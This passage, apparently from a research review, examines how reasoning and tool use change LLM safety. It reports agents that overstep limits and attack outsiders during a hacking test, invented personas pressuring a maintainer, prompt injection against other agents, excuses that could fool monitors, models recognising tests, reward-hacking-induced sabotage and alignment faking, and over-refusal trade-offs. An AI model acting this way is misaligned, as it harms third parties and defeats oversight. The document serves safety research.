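Ordinary reasoning may fail to improve refusal because training hasn't taught the model what to reason about. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. If this works, thinking should help the model refuse a disguised harmful request and recognise a harmless one that sounds alarming.

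Ri and colleagues tested several later methods that share this aim. The simplest form of SafePath involves no training and starts the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let's think about safety first." STAR-1 trains a model on 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies. RAPO, from 2026, rewards safety reasoning whose depth matches the risk of the request. Each cell of the table gives the share of harmful requests the model complied with, followed by the share of harmless requests it refused. Lower is better for both.

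| Model | Original | SafePath sentence | STAR-1 | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 41.0% / 45.5% | 34.7% / 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 39.2% / 49.8% | 17.7% / 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 55.4% / 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 71.7% / 14.8% | 44.0% / 67.5% |

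No method in the table reduced both harmful compliance and mistaken refusals in any model. Ri and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly trade one kind of error for the other. That is a little too harsh on RAPO, which reduced harmful compliance in Qwen and Olmo by far more than it raised mistaken refusals. The average of the two error rates fell by about 12 points in each of those models, but rose by about 12 points in Phi and 20 in GPT-OSS, so RAPO does not work reliably across models. The harmless prompts are also unusually hard, which makes the increase in mistaken refusals look larger than it would be in everyday use.

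GPT-OSS was the only model in this study that became more cautious when thinking was switched on, and it comes from OpenAI, which developed deliberative alignment. Its training might explain the difference, but the experiment does not test that, or deliberative alignment as OpenAI uses it in larger commercial models.

Safety training can also make a model worse at other reasoning tasks. In Mao and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, R2D, another method that teaches a model to reason about safety, cut the average success rate of attacks from 41.7% to 13.5%. But the model's average score on science, mathematics and coding problems fell from 81.3% to 61.4%. Mao and colleagues instead rewrote only the steps in which a model's reasoning led it to answer harmful requests, then trained the model on the corrected reasoning. Attacks then succeeded 11.5% of the time, and the problem-solving score fell only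 to 79.9%. However, they did not report how often the model refused harmless requests, and Ri and colleagues' results suggest that such training often increases these refusals.

Apart from the test of the SafePath sentence, these experiments compare a model before and after training. They measure the combined effect of everything in the training, including its examples of refusals, but not how much the reasoning contributes. Switching thinking off in the trained model would help to isolate that contribution.

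### Thinking in agents under attack

An agent can reason about tool results as well as the request. It can also use its reasoning to carry out a harmful task more competently. In AgentHarm, GPT-4o refused more often when asked to reason about its tool calls. The evidence is less encouraging for attacks that come from outside the conversation.

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulation of food delivery, in-store services and online travel booking. The agents do ordinary errands, and attacks are designed to make them break a safety rule, for example by paying from someone else's account or ordering food that contains an allergen. An attack can enter through the user's request, the environment (such as a product description), the agent's memory, a tool result or the system prompt. Each combination of domain and attack route had 50 tasks.

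Four of the seven models could be run with thinking on or off. The table shows how many percentage points attack success changed with thinking on. Where it lists three figures, they are for delivery, in-store and travel, in that order.

| Route of the attack | Success fell with thinking | Success rose with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Kimi-K2 (−8, −16, −2) | Qwen-Plus (+30, +28, +14) |
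| Environment | DeepSeek-V3.2 (in-store −2, travel −6); Claude Haiku 4.5 (travel −2) | Kimi-K2 (+2, +10, +4); Qwen-Plus (delivery +18, in-store +8) |
| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 (−8, −8, −8) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (+14, +10, +5); Qwen-Plus (+6, +26, +13) |
| Tool results | At most a minority of cases | Most cases |
| System prompt | None | Every model in every domain, by up to 42 (Qwen-Plus, travel) |

With 50 tasks in each mode, one task is worth two points, so many of the small changes could be due to chance. The published changes of +5 and +13 are not multiples of two, which suggests that some runs were missing or that the figures contain errors. The pattern for poisoned system prompts is more convincing because all 12 results rose. If thinking made no difference and the results were independent, the probability of this would be at most 1 in 4,096. The results are not fully independent, since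 each model appears three times, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

Zheng and colleagues argue that agents trust their system prompt and tool results, and that reasoning leads them to build consistent justifications for poisoned instructions instead of questioning them. In one scenario, a poisoned system prompt told agents to send payments to a "platform subsidy account" that belonged to a third party. When users asked about these payments, some agents defended them as official subsidies.

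This account fits the pattern, but the experiment does not test it directly. Thinking may simply make agents better at following instructions, whoever wrote them. A system prompt normally comes from the developer, so an agent that follows it is usually behaving as intended. A further experiment could separate the two explanations by testing whether thinking also improves compliance with legitimate instructions in the same position.

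*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) similarly found that thinking made agents built on Qwen-Flash easier to hijack through prompt injection in most of the settings it tested.

None of these experiments tests all four combinations of thinking on or off and tools present or absent. The chat studies switch thinking on and off without tools, and Risky-Bench does so only with tools, on different models and tasks. We therefore cannot tell whether tools change the effect of reasoning on any one model.

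### Reasoning effort and tool use

When a model's reasoning cannot be switched off, experimenters can still vary its reasoning effort. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) did this with GPT-6 Astra, in tests where a coding agent acts in the physical world. Attacks succeeded 72% of the time at low effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. The model did not refuse at any setting, even when the instruction was openly harmful.

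The model made no refusals that higher effort could have weakened, so the extra effort more likely made the agent better at finishing the tasks. The percentages match 26 successes out of 36, 27 out of 36 and 33 out of 35, so the gap between low and high effort is about seven cases.

Effort can also change which tools an agent uses. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, asked agents to rank seven items, such as beauty products or job postings. One description truthfully said that its item was free of something that does not exist, such as "blizyester". The researchers recorded whether the agent searched the web for the word. Raising effort from low to medium generally raised the search rate, although not every increase was statistically significant. Stronger models also searched more than weaker ones from the same developer. Each agent could make only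 one search, so the true rates may be higher.

In this attack, the advertiser also plants web pages that link the invented ingredient to some harm. An agent that sensibly looks up the unfamiliar ingredient may find these pages and rank the "blizyester-free" product above its competitors to protect the user. When given such a warning as a search result, the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their rankings in most categories. So more reasoning could expose an agent to manipulation by making it look up more unfamiliar terms, even if it judges what it reads no differently.

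Reasoning does not always increase tool use. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where thinking led an agent to skip a tool it needed, or to assume a document was unavailable without trying to fetch it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), agents that deliberated for longer made fewer tool calls, and more of those calls worked. These results concern ordinary tasks, but they suggest that thinking could change how often an agent makes unsafe calls just by changing how often it calls tools.

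### A safety check inside the loop

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, do not leave it to general reasoning to raise safety questions. Their method, MOSAIC, gives the agent a fixed sequence at each step:

1. The agent writes a plan.
2. It can then write a separate safety check, which considers matters such as harmful intent, sensitive data and whether the action can be undone. This step is optional.
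3. It calls a tool, gives a final answer or calls a special refusal tool, which ends the run and records a reason.

Agarwal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to follow this sequence. The model produced four runs for each training task. A judge model then compared every pair of runs and chose the safer and more appropriate one. A run earned one point for each comparison it won and half a point for each tie. The reward also favoured correctly formatted output and penalised very long turns.

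They then tested the agents on AgentHarm and on Agent Security Bench, a test of prompt injection. The table shows results before and after training.

| Model | Refused harmful tasks | Refused harmless tasks | Injection through tool results succeeded | Completed harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
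| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 30% → 18% | 84% → 79% |

The training tended to correct each model's main weakness. Qwen2.5-7B became more cautious, while Phi-4, which had refused nearly half of the harmless tasks, became more useful but easier to attack. On a separate privacy test, Qwen2.5-7B leaked private information in 26% of runs instead of 32%, and its answers were slightly more helpful.

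Most of these results come from a single training run. Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times with the same settings, and its refusal rate on harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94%. The lowest rate was barely above the untrained model's 74%. The model completed an average of 92% of harmless tasks in these runs, so the fall from 90% to 84% in the table is probably due to chance.

To find out what the separate check contributes, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the refusal tool but without the check, so any reasoning about safety had to happen in the plan. This version refused 59% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for full MOSAIC, which was outside the range of the six repeated runs. But it also refused fewer harmless tasks (7% against 15%), and injection through tool results succeeded less often (24% against 33%). The check seems mainly to make this model more likely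 to refuse, rather than safer in every respect.

The training method also affected the results. When the judge labelled each run separately instead of comparing pairs of runs, the refusal rate was 79%, and injection through tool results succeeded 44% of the time.

The check may matter less for models that already reason at length. After training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a separate check on 72% of its turns in AgentHarm, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking did so on only 0.1%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking kept its safety reasoning in its ordinary thinking and still refused 89% of harmful tasks, even though its average turn on those tasks shrank from 983 tokens to 258. This model reasoned much less without refusing less often, so the amount of text a model writes is a poor guide to how carefully it considers safety.

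Agarwal and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the MOSAIC prompt and the refusal tool without training them. The reported refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from zero to 92% for GPT-4o and 91% for GPT-5, and the rate on harmless tasks rose from zero to 19% and 24%. The starting figure of zero is doubtful, since Andriushchenko and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused nearly half of AgentHarm's requests. GPT-5's initial harm score was also only 0.11, compared with 0.68 on harmless tasks, which would be odd for a model that never refused. The baseline had no refusal tool, and refusals in plain text may not have counted. The harm scores, which are a better guide, fell from 0.31 to 0.07 for GPT-4o and from 0.11 to 0.06 for GPT-5.

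### Where in the loop the reasoning happens

Switching thinking on in an agent usually adds reasoning before the first tool call and between later calls, and the two could affect safety differently. Reasoning at the start can help the model recognise a harmful request, but the model cannot yet see instructions hidden in later tool results. Reasoning between calls could help it notice such an instruction or lead it to justify following it, as Zheng and colleagues suggest.

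No published safety experiment appears to vary only where the reasoning occurs. The closest experiments vary how much of its earlier reasoning the model can still see, and they measure task performance rather than safety. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compared an agent that kept its reasoning from earlier turns with one that had it removed before each new step. Keeping the reasoning improved results, especially on long search and programming tasks. *DeepTool* (2026) also found that keeping it improved results on all seven of its benchmarks, and suggests that an agent which loses its earlier reasoning must keep rebuilding its constraints and partial conclusions from the tool results.

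If those constraints include safety rules, keeping the reasoning might make an agent safer. It could equally preserve a bad justification, so that an agent that has wrongly concluded a payment is authorised never reconsiders. Researchers could test this by running the same comparison on a safety benchmark. That test would not isolate the effect of interleaved reasoning, because the model reasons at every step in both versions and there is no version in which it reasons only before the first call.

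## Agents observed in realistic tests

Most of the experiments so far begin with a harmful request and use tools that cannot hurt anyone. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave agents a legitimate task and a working internet connection, and a few of them targeted strangers to finish it. Nobody had asked them to do this, so there was no harmful request for them to refuse.

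### Nineteen unauthorised actions

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of how well models can break into computer networks. Seven models worked on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In each run, an agent worked alone over many steps to complete a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

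On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped the runs within an hour and then reviewed all of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

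In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project unconnected to the test. It then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. It also tried to redirect other people's AI coding assistants through prompt injection. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The rate of 9 runs in 43 is hard to interpret, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages telling other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the instructions also wrongly told the model that the intended route was off limits, which made an honest solution very difficult and perhaps impossible. But some agents broke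 the limits even in runs with correct instructions, so this error cannot fully explain their behaviour. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

The incident shows what an agent can do under these conditions, but not how much the tools contributed, because there was no chat run to compare it with. It is not obvious what such a run would look like, since a chatbot given the same challenge could only describe a plan. The nearest equivalent is to ask the model what it thinks of the attack, which AISI did in its follow-up investigation.

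### Asking the model and letting it continue

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run at AISI without an internet connection. When a run grows longer than the text a model can read at once, the scaffold replaces the earlier record with a summary, a step called compaction. The researchers made such a summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change. Starting from this summary, they let the agent continue for up to 50 turns in some trials, while a simulator made up realistic tool results. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the task allowed.

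They then edited the summary, adding up to 16 hints or statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But even with all 16, it went on attacking in every run.

A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Three attacks is still a poor result for such a plain instruction, but the drop suggests that the model responded far more to a direct order than to facts that should have led it not to attack.

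The model drew the right conclusion from the same summary when someone asked, so ignorance cannot explain the attacks. Rodríguez and colleagues found something similar in much smaller models. When these models had tools, they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally but refused fewer of the harmful ones.

The shared summary makes this a much better comparison than the original incident, though it is not a matched test of chat against tools. Asking about the maintainer draws the model's attention to the maintainer, whereas an agent working on a hard task may never raise the subject. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the agent the question partway through a run and then letting the run continue.

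The results also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between what models said and what they did only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

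### Excuses that all point one way

Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, but its arguments were weak. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers. All seven models used some of them, and Mythos 5 used the most. Every invalid argument they observed supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. If the models were just bad at weighing evidence, they should have made mistakes in both directions. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

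The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning and think the motive is probably to finish the task. They say their evidence for the cause is indirect, since they had no access to information about the training. The pattern is similar to the self-jailbreaks that Mao and colleagues found in chat, where a model notices a harm and then reasons its way into going ahead anyway.

Such reasoning could also mislead the software that monitors agents. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in a separate incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's excuses made the behaviour look acceptable. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have immediately flagged the behaviour in the AISI incident.

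### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day as AISI's investigation, called the episode a serious failure of alignment. Anthropic judged the overreach somewhat less severe than in an earlier case where Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, because this time the model had first tried to solve the task within the rules. But it considered the dishonesty worse, since it had never seen the model try to manipulate real people in this way.

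Anthropic also replayed the run many times without real internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the results:

| Start of the replay | What Anthropic measured | Unedited | Edited | The edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Began the attack | 83% | 13% | Model's earlier reasoning notes possible harm to real people |
| Middle or late in the attack | Stopped unprompted | 2% | 5% | Transcript shows that the developers are real |

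The first row seems to contradict AISI, which found that evidence of a real target made no difference. The second row agrees with AISI, whose replays also began late, when the malicious change was ready to submit. Anthropic suggests that a model which might have held back at the start rarely stops once the attack is under way. Nawal and colleagues proposed something similar for web search, where models were more likely to complete a harmful request after they fetched a page for it.

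Momentum is one possible explanation, but the two edits differed in type as well as timing. The early edit changed the model's own reasoning, while the late one changed the evidence it was given. A model might act on a concern that appears to be its own but ignore a fact it has to interpret. Making the same edit at both points would distinguish between these explanations.

In the early result, changing the model's written reasoning lowered the attack rate by 70 percentage points. Ri and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of a model's reasoning in chat made little difference to whether it refused. The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic supplied a thought that the model usually did not produce on its own. Reasoning between actions may be able to prevent harm even if models seldom use it that way.

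### Eight models in 100 scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether Mythos 5 was an isolated case. Each scenario set a hacking challenge with a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers recorded how far each agent went towards attacking an outsider. The last stage was an attempt to deliver malicious code. The table shows how often the agents reached that stage and, when they did not, the main explanation they gave in their reasoning.

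| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
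| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but Opus 5.5 mostly declined to attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because the model often reached its text limit before the run ended.

The results also show that starting an attack and continuing one are different tendencies. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never reached the last stage here, but they often continued the attack in the replays, where they started from a plan that Mythos 5 had already made. In Anthropic's replays, newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. A safety test that starts in the middle of a run can therefore make a model look much worse than a test that starts at the beginning. Both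 kinds of test are realistic, since agents often take over unfinished work.

None of these rates applies to everyday use, because every scenario involved hacking, began after repeated failure, and ran with the usual filters off. Agents have also overstepped in other kinds of work, but the evidence is isolated cases, which don't show how often this happens. Bot Mutiny mentions a statistics project at Anthropic in which Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts without being asked. Anthropic describes an autonomous OpenClaw agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

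### What a system card can miss

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports the models' safety results, rates Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting malicious attacks when working as an agent. Mythos 5 also had the best result Anthropic had seen on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But in AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8.

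These results are compatible because they measure different things. The card's tests measure whether an outsider can turn the agent against its user. In AISI's scenarios, the agent went too far in serving its user and harmed an outsider. Resisting hidden instructions does not protect against a harmful plan that the model itself produces.

When a system card gives one refusal rate for chat and another for agents, the two rates may not be comparable either, since they may come from different requests and scoring rules.

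### When a model suspects a test

A model's suspicions can distort the results of a simulated test in either direction. If the model suspects that its surroundings are simulated, it may attack a target it would leave alone in reality, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. It may also behave better than usual, and so look safer than it is, if it suspects that researchers are checking its conduct.

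Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' reasoning for statements that the environment was real or simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others. This makes Astra's 32% attack rate hard to interpret, and the researchers left the model out of the replays for the same reason. The other seven models stated more often that the internet services they reached were real than that they were simulated.

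Mythos 5 considered the second possibility, that it might be in a test of alignment, during the task in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models considered this much more often and attacked much less. They may have become better aligned or better at recognising this kind of test, but AISI's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified it as a test of alignment 45% of the time, far more often than it had raised the idea unprompted. A model's ability to recognise a test when asked is therefore a poor guide to how often it thinks about being tested while working.

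AISI took these measurements only in agent settings, but a 2025 study compared agents with chat. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people recognised tests more easily in agent transcripts than in chat.

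This difference could bias a comparison between the two settings. Suppose that, with or without tools, a model complies with 30% of harmful requests when it doesn't suspect a test and 5% when it does. If it suspects a test in 10% of chats, it will comply 27.5% of the time in chat (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 5). If it suspects a test in 60% of agent runs, it will comply 15% of the time as an agent (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5). Tools would appear to make the model safer, although they only made it suspect a test more often. If the model instead suspected a harmless simulation and complied more often as a result, tools would appear to make it less safe.

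Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model writes that its surroundings are simulated. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. Anthropic investigated separate incidents in which the developer had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that behaves well only when it believes the stakes are real can cause harm if it mistakes a real setting for a simulation.

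### Safety training that covers only chat

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not check this, but researchers at Anthropic had controlled the training in an earlier experiment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that it appears to pass its tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, earned a reward.

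The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agentic ones. Safety training can therefore fix a model's behaviour in conversation while leaving much of the problem in place elsewhere, and a developer who tested only in chat would miss what remains. The two kinds of test used different tasks, so the gap between their results does not measure the effect of tools.

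More varied safety training reduced the problem, which suggests that the narrow range of the chat prompts caused it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting also helped. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, apparently because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being malicious.

The researchers had deliberately exposed this model to cheating, so the 12% figure does not measure how often commercial models sabotage work. Training on text does sometimes transfer, as it did in three of Nawal and colleagues' small models. But those models had to make only one decision, whether to fetch a web page, which is much closer to an ordinary chat refusal than to hours of work on a task that keeps failing.
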